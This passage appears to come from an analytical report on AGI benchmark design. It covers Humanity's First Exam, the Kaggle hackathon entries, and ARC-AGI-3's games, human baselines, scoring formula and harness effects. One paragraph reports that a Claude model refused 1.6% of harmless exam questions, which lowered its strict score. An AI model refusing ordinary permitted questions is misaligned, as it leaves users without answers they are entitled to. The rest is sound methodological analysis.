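These criteria don't tell a designer which of two sound sets of items to add. Li and colleagues suggest choosing important topics on which the models rank in an unexpected order. They use a regression, a statistical method of prediction, to estimate each model's accuracy on the new items from its accuracy on older benchmarks. Then they compare the predicted ranking with the actual one:

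novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy

If the two rankings are identical, the correlation is 1 and the novelty is 0. Using this method, Li and colleagues found that Gemini Pro, then one of the strongest models on existing history tests, did worse than some much smaller models on questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

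High novelty is a reason to reread the items, because a wrong answer key also produces surprising rankings. If there are about as many older benchmarks as models, the regression can fit almost any result perfectly, so that even a test that measures something new gets a novelty of zero.

### What different tasks reveal

| Type of task | What success suggests | What else could explain it | Grading | Main cost |
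|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exam questions | Specialist knowledge and the ability to apply it | Recall of a published solution | Answer key | Experts to write and check questions |
| Tests of one ability | A particular strength, such as attention | Another skill that the task happens to need | Answer key or calculated best answer | Careful design and control tasks |
| Novel puzzles | Working out a rule from a few examples | Massive search, or practice on similar puzzles | Exact match | Inventing puzzles and trying them on people |
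| Interactive environments | Exploring, planning and learning during the test | A well-made harness | Program that tracks the outcome | Building the environments and running many turns |
| Real work projects | Usefulness in that kind of work | Past training on very similar projects | Experts or clients judge the result | Expert time for every new submission |

The best-known set of expert questions is Humanity's Last Exam, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes as a 2,500-question test of expert knowledge. Such questions are hard to write but easy to mark, and at first they leave models a lot of room to improve. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way there or partly remembered a textbook. Most adults would presumably score close to zero, so the exam is also a poor way to compare a model with a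 typical person, a comparison that several definitions of AGI require.

Novel puzzles reduce the role of knowledge. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, states that a human study established that people could solve all the ARC-AGI-2 tasks without training. Between two and ten people attempted each task, so the result means that at least one person could solve each puzzle, but a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

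Success on puzzles can come from search rather than reasoning, because a program can try thousands of possible rules until one fits the examples. ARC Prize (2024), which runs the competition, reports that brute-force search had solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by 2020. More recently, Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. They regard this as a modest form of fluid intelligence. That is more doubtful under Chollet's definition, because the programmers supplied pattern-matchers for the kinds of knowledge the puzzles assume.

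Scores on grid puzzles have risen fast. The winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.20 per task. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with a system that scored 91.25% on hidden grid puzzles.

In an interactive environment, the solver has to act to get information that a grid puzzle would show all at once. ARC Prize (2026) describes the games in ARC-AGI-3 as requiring players to explore, plan over many moves, and set their own goals when the objective is unclear. The harness around the model matters more in these games than in grid puzzles. For example, the winner of the competition's first milestone prize used a small language model that played by writing and running Python code.

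Real work projects, such as the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index, come closest to showing employers what they want to know, but they are much less useful for finding out why a model failed. If a client rejects a model's animation, the model may have misread the brief, planned badly or failed to notice a flaw in its own work. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests of separate abilities, to explain failures, and realistic tests, to decide whether to deploy a system.

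The mix of tasks should depend on the definition of AGI. A benchmark that uses the definition in OpenAI's charter needs mostly work projects. One that uses Chollet's definition needs puzzles and games, and one that measures a profile of ten faculties needs many tests of single abilities.

### Humanity's First Exam

Unlike expert exams, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of 544 items that most people find easy. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, is meant to test whether models get such items right every time. In one item, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

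Kelly and colleagues began with simple mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media. They collected a pilot set of 500 questions, found that many of them mixed several skills, and listed 23 narrower abilities. Then they wrote new questions for each ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure seemed absurd for such a capable system. They also wrote four variants of each question, with different names, objects or layouts, and at least one model had to get each variant wrong too. This produced 315 families of five questions.

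Four people then tried the original question in each family, without calculators or other tools. Kelly and colleagues dropped the 64 families where fewer than three people solved it, which left 251. An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong answers and unfaithful variants removed another 115, nearly half. That is a surprisingly high rate for questions meant to be elementary, and a good reason to audit any benchmark. Finally, the researchers cut one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four.

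The filtering also changed the benchmark's coverage. Three of the 23 abilities lost all their items: analogies, reasoning about probability, and arithmetic with dates and times. Of the remaining families, 51 test vision and only 18 test reasoning and language. The overall score reflects these proportions, which resulted from the filtering rather than from a theory of which abilities matter.

Each model attempted every item six times. The ordinary score is the average share of correct answers. The stricter score estimates how often a model would answer all four items in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. For an item with c correct attempts out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all correct is

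C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Six correct attempts give 1, and five give 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four items' results. A model that makes one mistake in 24 attempts at a family therefore gets 96% on the ordinary score and 33% on the strict one.

The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 18.6%. Refusals counted as failures, so Claude Opus 5.5, which refused 1.6% of the time, had its strict score lowered from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues reasonably say that a model should not refuse harmless questions, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model can count mugs.

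They conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do elementary tasks, because the models almost always get something right in each family. That is a lenient standard, since one correct answer in 16, to any of four related questions, is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest a different explanation. It solved 97.9% of the items at least once in four tries and 97.5% every time, so its remaining errors came mostly from about 11 items that it almost never solved, rather than from inconsistency. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from items that a model failed on all six attempts.

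Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Many visual errors are to be expected when 58% of the items include an image, but the top nine models also did worse on families with images (strict scores of 64% to 89%) than on text (83% to 97%). Extra reasoning did little to help with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

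People's individual answers to the original questions that were kept were correct 90.8% of the time, and even this figure is inflated, because Kelly and colleagues had discarded the questions that people often got wrong. The best models score higher than that on a single try. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%.

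The pattern of errors is more informative than the total scores. People did best on the vision questions, where models did worst, and across 19 abilities the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The exam is therefore good evidence that different abilities are hard for people and for models. It doesn't show the size of the gap on any ability, because people and models were scored on different sets of questions and only the order of the abilities can be compared. It is also poor evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, since each question was chosen partly because some model got it wrong.

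Tests of this kind can also become outdated quickly. SimpleBench, an earlier set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. The statement on its website that people outperformed every model tested is now crossed out.

### Filling the gaps

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, held a hackathon in March and April 2026 to fill the gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes for new benchmarks of these four faculties and of executive functions.

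Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the two prizes for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a first-hand account by one of its two makers, explains the design. In the farm games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a good player has to drop the old plan. In one game, Claude Haiku noted that it could no longer finish its farm in time, called this a critical mistake, and kept building.

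Games like this are expensive to run. Turn Bench has eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game can last 20 turns or more, so one model may have to produce 16,000 responses. To save money, Turn Bench ended a farm game as soon as the model switched to the right strategy and counted it as a win. This is sensible if the aim is to test flexibility, but the score no longer shows whether the model would have carried the plan through. Five people found the games trivial. Turn Bench also acknowledges that nothing yet connects its scores with performance at real work.

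The same account proposes testing metacognition by making a model bet instead of asking how confident it is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model trying to maximise its expected score should answer only if it thinks it has at least a 75% chance of being right. By varying the stakes, a tester can infer the model's confidence from its choices, provided that the model is pursuing that goal.

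Another entry, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), tests planning with staff rosters. Software calculates the best possible roster, so the grader can award partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. The models averaged 81.5 on small rosters, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, which have up to 3,360 places to fill. The entry interprets this decline as showing where each model's capacity for planning runs out. But a model could also lose points on a large roster by making mistakes as it writes the roster out. Asking it to copy a finished roster of the same size would help to distinguish copying mistakes from planning failures.

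One of the six tasks in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) also came from the hackathon. The battery has 98 items on learning, 90 on metacognition, 116 on social cognition and 60 on attention. The learning items use invented words to test second-order generalisation, which means learning what kind of rule to expect. For example, a child who has learned that "ball" and "box" each name things of one shape may guess that the next new word will too. Testing for this kind of generalisation is a better test of learning than asking the model to repeat the words, but a test within one conversation cannot show whether the model will remember anything next week.

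People also disagree about the answers to questions that test social cognition. *PsycheMME* (2026) tests social understanding with questions about videos. Five people each answered 300 of the questions, and 85% of their answers matched the answer key. A model that scores 95% might understand people unusually well, or it might have learned the preferences of whoever wrote the key.

The hackathon awarded its prizes on 1 June. According to nocode.tech's opinion article *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark by Eros GenAI that tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another grand-prize winner was "blatant AI slop". If the complaints are right, they reflect badly on the judging. Neither the complaints nor the prize shows whether the benchmark works, which requires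 an audit of whether its items are correct and measure the intended ability. Google DeepMind has since started a second hackathon alongside Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that this hackathon lasts three weeks and offers $50,000 for tasks that frontier models still fail.

### Two plans for 300 items

The number of items given to each ability can decide which model wins, even when the items are excellent. Suppose one designer gives each of the ten faculties the same number of items. Another follows OpenAI's charter and allots items according to how much paid work depends on each faculty. Nobody has reliable figures for this, so the second plan below is invented, as are the two models, Elm and Rowan.

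| Faculty | Items, equal plan | Items, work plan | Elm | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 30 | 30 | 90% | 70% |
| Generation | 30 | 50 | 90% | 70% |
| Memory | 30 | 40 | 90% | 70% |
| Reasoning | 30 | 40 | 90% | 70% |
| Problem solving | 30 | 70 | 90% | 70% |
| Attention | 30 | 10 | 40% | 70% |
| Learning | 30 | 10 | 40% | 70% |
| Metacognition | 30 | 10 | 40% | 70% |
| Executive functions | 30 | 20 | 40% | 70% |
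| Social cognition | 30 | 20 | 40% | 70% |
| **Total score** | | | **65% or 78%** | **70% or 70%** |

Under the equal plan, Elm passes 135 of the 150 items in its five strong faculties and 60 of the other 150, for a total of 195, or 65%. Rowan passes 210 and wins. Under the work plan, Elm's strong faculties have 230 items. Elm passes 207 of them and 28 of the other 70, so it wins with 235, or 78%, while Rowan still passes 210. The models are the same under both plans, but Elm wins whenever its strong faculties have more than 180 of the 300 items.

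The ranking of models in Humanity's First Exam depends partly on the mix of task types. On the strict score, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Hydrogen by 73.7% to 68.9% overall. Fable leads by 62.4% to 47.9% on vision, but Hydrogen leads by 93.3% to 83.3% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. If those tasks made up 60% of the exam and the other three categories shared the rest equally, Hydrogen would win by about 82% to 79%. The margins of error on these category scores overlap, so a new set of questions might also change the order.

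## How ARC-AGI-3 was built and scored

Every task in ARC-AGI-3 is a small video game that the player has never seen before, and the tasks are not divided among different faculties. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, the ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is close to the definition given by Chollet, who designed the benchmark. To test for AGI in this sense, ARC Prize needed games that nobody could have practised, a record of how people play them for the first time, and a rule for turning move counts into a measure of learning.

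### What the player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the player can press one of five keys (four of which usually stand for up, down, left and right), click on any cell, or undo. Each game uses some of these actions, and the player can also restart a level. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help. Winning one level opens the next, and the 25 public games have six to ten levels each.

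A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, how to reply, and which actions are available. It is not told what the actions do or what counts as winning. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a movable mirror line. The player has to discover these rules by pressing keys and watching the screen.

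ARC Prize wanted to test four abilities, and the mirror game requires all of them. The player explores by trying keys to see what moves, models the game by working out that the pieces mirror one another, and sets a goal by guessing that the yellow cells are targets. The player then plans and executes a sequence of moves that covers the targets, changing it when something unexpected happens. The score does not separate these abilities. If a model gets stuck on level 3, the result shows where it failed but not whether it misunderstood the mirror or planned badly.

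The games seem to require exploration. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games. In only 4% of cases, a player recognised how some part of a game worked before seeing it happen.

### Rules for the designers

ARC Prize set up its own game studio and gave the designers a list of constraints. A game may assume only core knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. It may not contain letters, numbers, recognisable pictures (such as a key or a flower) or cultural conventions (such as green for "go"). The games have four-character codes like "ls20" for names, because a descriptive title could give away the goal.

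Each game must have at least six levels and several mechanics, or rules for how things behave. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize did not want games with a single mechanic that only get bigger. The public games seem to meet the requirement for several mechanics, since Liu and colleagues catalogued 320 that players need to finish them, or about 13 per game.

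The designers also had to make every game different from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. ARC Prize tested the second requirement by comparing the lengths of computer programs that solve the games. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at most half the combined length of two programs that solve them separately.

This test is more lenient than it looks. Suppose two games each have a 500-line solution, and half of each solution is the same logic. A combined program needs that logic only once, so it takes 750 lines, only 25% less than the original 1,000, and the games pass as distinct. If both original programs are as short as possible, the combined program can never be less than half their total length, because it has to be at least as long as the longer of the two. The test would then catch only near-duplicates. Real programs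 contain some unnecessary code, so it may catch a few more, but a designer who wants varied games should set a stricter threshold.

Liu and colleagues report that people also drew analogies to knowledge from outside the benchmark in about a quarter of their playthroughs. One player, for example, mistook an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games. AI agents drew such analogies about as often, comparing one game to peg solitaire and another to the puzzle Lights Out. An analogy can mislead, but the right one gives a player an initial advantage that is scored as fast learning.

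### Keeping luck out

A game that a player can win by pressing keys at random does not test learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) acknowledges that some of the six games in a trial version were "too friendly to random search". The program that won the preview competition learned which actions change the screen and tried those first. It made 255,964 moves and completed 18 levels.

For the full benchmark, ARC Prize ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they never win a level after the tutorial. It also mapped each level as a graph, in which points are game states and arrows are the actions that lead from one state to another. Software can use the graph to calculate how often a random player would reach a winning state, or to set bounds on that rate when the graph is too large to explore fully. ARC Prize accepted at most one win in 10,000 tries.

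Some tutorial levels do not meet this limit. The example graph in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper is of the first level of ls20, which a random player wins once in 355 tries. ARC Prize accepts some lucky wins in tutorials, and they add little to the score because the first level has the smallest weight.

The limit also offers little protection against programs that search more cleverly. Suppose a player wins a level by clicking two particular cells in the right order. On a grid of 4,096 cells, two random clicks succeed about once in 17 million tries. But if the screen shows ten objects and a program clicks only on those, it succeeds once in 100 tries. Such a program still wastes many moves, which the scoring rule has to penalise.

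### Three sets of games

ARC Prize divided the 135 finished games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people and developers what the benchmark is like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing frontier models through their developers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | Judging the ARC Prize competition |

The semi-private games could leak, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies that run the models. While ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, and the private games use many mechanics that do not appear in the public set. This makes it harder to prepare for the test by practising on the public games.

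ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set of games is harder. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the private games are much harder than the public ones for both people and AI. But in its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and says it expects models to score lower on them. ARC Prize has published human results only for the public games, so if the sets differ in difficulty, nobody outside ARC Prize can work out how well an average person does on the games that decide the official scores.

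### The human study

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with the data, reports 458.) Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 for coming and another $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with the same information as a model, and nobody told them the study was related to AI. After 20 minutes on a game, staff encouraged them to finish, and after 30 minutes they had to stop.

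At least ten people tried each game that ARC Prize considered for the benchmark. A game qualified if two or more of them, working independently, completed every level. If fewer did, it went back to its designer, who could use recordings of the attempts to see where people got stuck.

Requiring only two out of ten players to solve a game is a low bar. If the players are chosen at random, a game that one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of passing, and a game that one in five can solve has a 62% chance. With 414 candidates, some games that most people cannot finish were bound to pass.

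ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score means that at least one person solved each game, so a group could score 100% even if each member failed most of the games. The AI score is an average that also depends on how many moves the models used.

The published data on the public games allow a fairer comparison:

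| Measure of human performance | Result |
|---|---|
| Games that at least two people solved | 100% |
| Attempts in which the player finished every level | 42% (145 of 342) |
| Average score under the rule used for AI | About 48% |

In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. All ten players solved r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the 48% human score from the game logs. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its figure is plausible given how many attempts failed. In *momom2's shortform*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, momom2 made a rougher estimate of 40% to 80% from graphs in the paper.

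ARC-AGI-2 had the same problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, another forum post, reports that the benchmark's leaderboard listed humans at 100% when their average was about 53%. It suggests the average was low because people who have 90 minutes and earn a bonus for each solution do best by skipping anything hard. The ARC-AGI-3 sessions had the same incentive, and half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. ARC Prize excluded participants who were obviously rushing, but some of the remaining failures probably happened because people gave up, not because they were unable to solve the game.

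momom2 calls the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", a term for trying out analyses until one gives the desired result. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize published its criteria and most of the gap was real. A fair comparison at launch would have been about 48% for people against less than 1% for models. But once models scored above 50%, the difference between an average person and "100%" became important. A model with a score of 60% on the public games would be below the advertised human level and above the average participant.

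### The baseline comes from those who finished

ARC Prize scores a model against a human baseline for each level, which is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. If an even number of players completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. In the example in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the player with the third-fewest moves sets the baseline whether four or five people finish.

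Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 moves. The baseline is 40 moves. The four finishers score 115%, 115%, 100% and 44%, an average of 94%. The other six score zero, so the average for all ten is 37%. A model that needs 40 moves scores 100% and does better than seven of the ten people. "Human-level" therefore means using as few moves as a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than matching a typical player.

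Fewer people also finish the later levels of a game. At least six people completed the eighth level of bp35, but only two completed the ninth. In five of the 25 public games, the baseline for the last level, which has the largest weight, depends on two or three people. With so few, one player's lucky guess or long detour can change the baseline considerably. A designer who wants a steadier baseline should recruit enough people that a fair number finish the hardest levels, and should publish the completion rate alongside the baseline.

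At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best player's move count as the baseline instead of the median. In the example above, the baseline would be 30 moves, and a model that needed 40 would score 56% instead of 100%. ARC Prize changed the rule on 14 April 2026, after finding a level in which an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution. The second-best player may have just guessed right, and the original rule lowered everyone else's score for bad luck.

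People and models may also have different reasons to use few moves. Participants earned money for solving games, regardless of how many moves they used, and the official prompt does not ask models to limit their moves. But Han and colleagues, who built their own harness, told their models to use as few moves as possible. This instruction may explain some of the difference between their models' move counts and the human baseline.

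### From moves to a score

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). For each completed level, the score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. A level that the agent does not complete scores zero.

The game score is a weighted average, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its score is the smaller of these two numbers:

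(1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The second number is a cap, equal to the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Take a game with five levels and an agent that completes three of them:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
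| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | Fails | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Never reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **15** | **2.25** |

The agent scores 2.25 / 15, or 15%. The cap is 6 / 15, or 40%, so it has no effect. Of the 85 percentage points the agent loses, 60 are for the two levels it did not complete and 25 are for wasted moves on levels 2 and 3. Someone who sees only the 15% could easily miss that the agent completed three of the five levels.

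The *ARC-AGI-3* paper uses five levels in its formula and examples, although its design rules require at least six. With a sixth level, the weights would add up to 21, and the same performance would score 10.7%.

The 20 April 2026 version of the paper is also inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. The text gives 115%, but the formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which allows a score of about 132%. ARC Prize's online documentation supports the text, limiting level scores to 1.15. Han and colleagues, who used the official scoring program, and Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, also give the formula with the limit applied after squaring.

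The order of these two steps can noticeably change the score. If an agent in the same five-level game needs half the baseline number of moves on levels 1 to 4 but twice the baseline on level 5, it scores 85% when the limit is applied after squaring and 96.5% under the paper's formula, which applies it first. Anyone who recalculates scores from the paper alone could therefore get numbers that don't match the leaderboard.

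ARC Prize originally capped the score for each level at 100%. It raised that cap because a player who beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100% overall. Under the current rule, very efficient play on other levels can make up for a slow level, but the cap on the game score prevents it from making up for an unfinished one.

The scoring rule has changed more than once, so old scores need careful interpretation. During the preview, the score was not squared. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* dates the squaring and the level weights to 9 March 2026, about two weeks before launch, and the present caps to 14 April. ARC Prize estimates that the April changes, including the new baseline, raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That increase is trivial for people but matters for models that scored less than 1%.

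### Does squaring help?

ARC Prize squares the efficiency because it considers a simple ratio too generous. Under that ratio, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit, and the scores for near-human and much weaker play would be too close together.

This is true only near the top of the scale. If two agents have efficiencies x and y on a level, squaring changes the gap between them from x − y to

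x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y)

so the gap grows only if x and y add up to more than 1. For agents with efficiencies of 100% and 80%, it grows from 20 points to 36. For agents with efficiencies of 20% and 10%, it shrinks from 10 points to 3. momom2 objects that the score is therefore most informative close to human performance. At launch, when every model was near the floor, squaring made it harder to see which of them was furthest ahead.

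Squaring can change which agent ranks first over several levels, though not on a single level. In an example with two equally weighted levels, each with a baseline of 20 moves, Hazel needs 20 moves on one level and 80 on the other, while Maple needs 30 on both. Maple wins by 67% to 63% without squaring, but Hazel wins by 53% to 44% with it. The squared score favours an agent that plays some levels very well over one that plays all of them fairly well. There may be good reasons for this preference, but ARC Prize does not give any.

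For later models, the exponent may matter less than ARC Prize or its critics expected. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this remains true of brute-force programs but not of frontier models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. If a model completes levels efficiently or not at all, its score depends mostly on how many it completes.

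ARC Prize also uses squaring to justify a cost-saving rule, which stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. It argues that the rule hardly affects the score, because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%. But an agent stopped on level 3 also loses the chance to play levels 4 and 5, which it might have played well. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol more moves and time, with no other change, its score on the public games rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. This effect is modest, but larger than one would expect from ARC Prize's argument.

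### Why thinking is free

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for as long as its time limit allows, or use whatever tools the tester permits, without losing points. ARC Prize says it counts moves because doing so penalises blind trial and error, rewards players who learn from little experience and take few risks, and allows a direct comparison between people and machines.

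The second reason is the strongest because it fits Chollet's definition. Each move gives the player a little more experience of the game, while thinking about earlier moves provides no new information about the rules.

The first reason is only partly right, because the score penalises trial and error in the game but not in the agent's own computation. Banwait points out that this favours agents that analyse and plan extensively before they move. An agent that has worked out the rules can write a simulation of the game, try a million sequences of moves in it, and then play the best one. ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra do something similar in a harness that let it run code. In the game tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. Writing an accurate simulation requires understanding the game, so this is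 hardly cheating, but finding the solution afterwards may depend more on computing power than on insight.

The comparison between models and people is fair in the number of moves, but not in time or money. Participants had to stop after 30 minutes, while Han and colleagues report that the official test allows models 12 hours. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games, or roughly $340 per game. It paid participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the move count as a single measure of data, time, computation and risk, but a model can use few moves and still be slow and expensive. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows the cost of each run next to its score, which is better than combining everything into one number.

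The score also stops rising once an agent finishes every level in about as many actions as the baseline. With Han and colleagues' harness, Claude Opus 5.0 scored 100% on the public games. It used 7,302 actions, 57% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135, but would have received the same score if it had matched the baseline. Han and colleagues also report the number of actions, because the score alone cannot show which of two systems that both score 100% needs less experience.

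## Test conditions: harness, tools, effort and cost

A benchmark score describes a model under particular test conditions, which include the harness, the tools, the amount of reasoning, and the limits on time and money. Changing these conditions can greatly change the score. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

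### One model, two harnesses

With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. After each move, it loses the private reasoning it did before replying. A person playing this way would forget every thought between moves and have to rely on a notepad.

The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features. For Astra, the harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long (compaction).

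ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
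| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Every adapter run scored higher and cost less than every standard run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter than at maximum effort without it. ARC Prize also compared the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. On these, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and were about 3.66 times as fast.

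The strangest result came with the Standard harness, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize gives no explanation. With reasoning switched off, the model may do its working in the reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of the working in private reasoning, which the harness discards. This would also explain why the run without reasoning was the most expensive, and why low effort scored higher than no reasoning with the adapter. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, but the gap equals almost ten complete games, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

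The adapter raised the score by more than 61 points even with reasoning switched off, when there should be little or nothing to preserve. So preserved reasoning can't be the whole reason for the adapter's advantage either. Much of that gain probably came from giving the model a fuller record of the game.

OpenAI had found a similar problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

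### How conditions change a ranking

If a harness raised every model's score by the same amount, it would not affect the ranking. But some models gain much more than others, as ARC Prize's results from December 2026 show:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter figure for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model. That score is far above Fable's score with the Standard harness, so it was presumably obtained with the adapter. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it with the adapter. All three models score close to the maximum with the adapter, so those scores show little of the difference between them.

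Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate a difference. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it published this comparison too. With the Standard harness and maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra's lead was still large, but about 55 points rather than 92.

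In other cases, a mismatched comparison doesn't even show which model is better. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol played the public games at maximum effort with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games at high effort in ARC Prize's own test. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testing window was too short to try other effort levels. Any of these differences could account for Sol's eight-point lead.

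### Harnesses built for the benchmark

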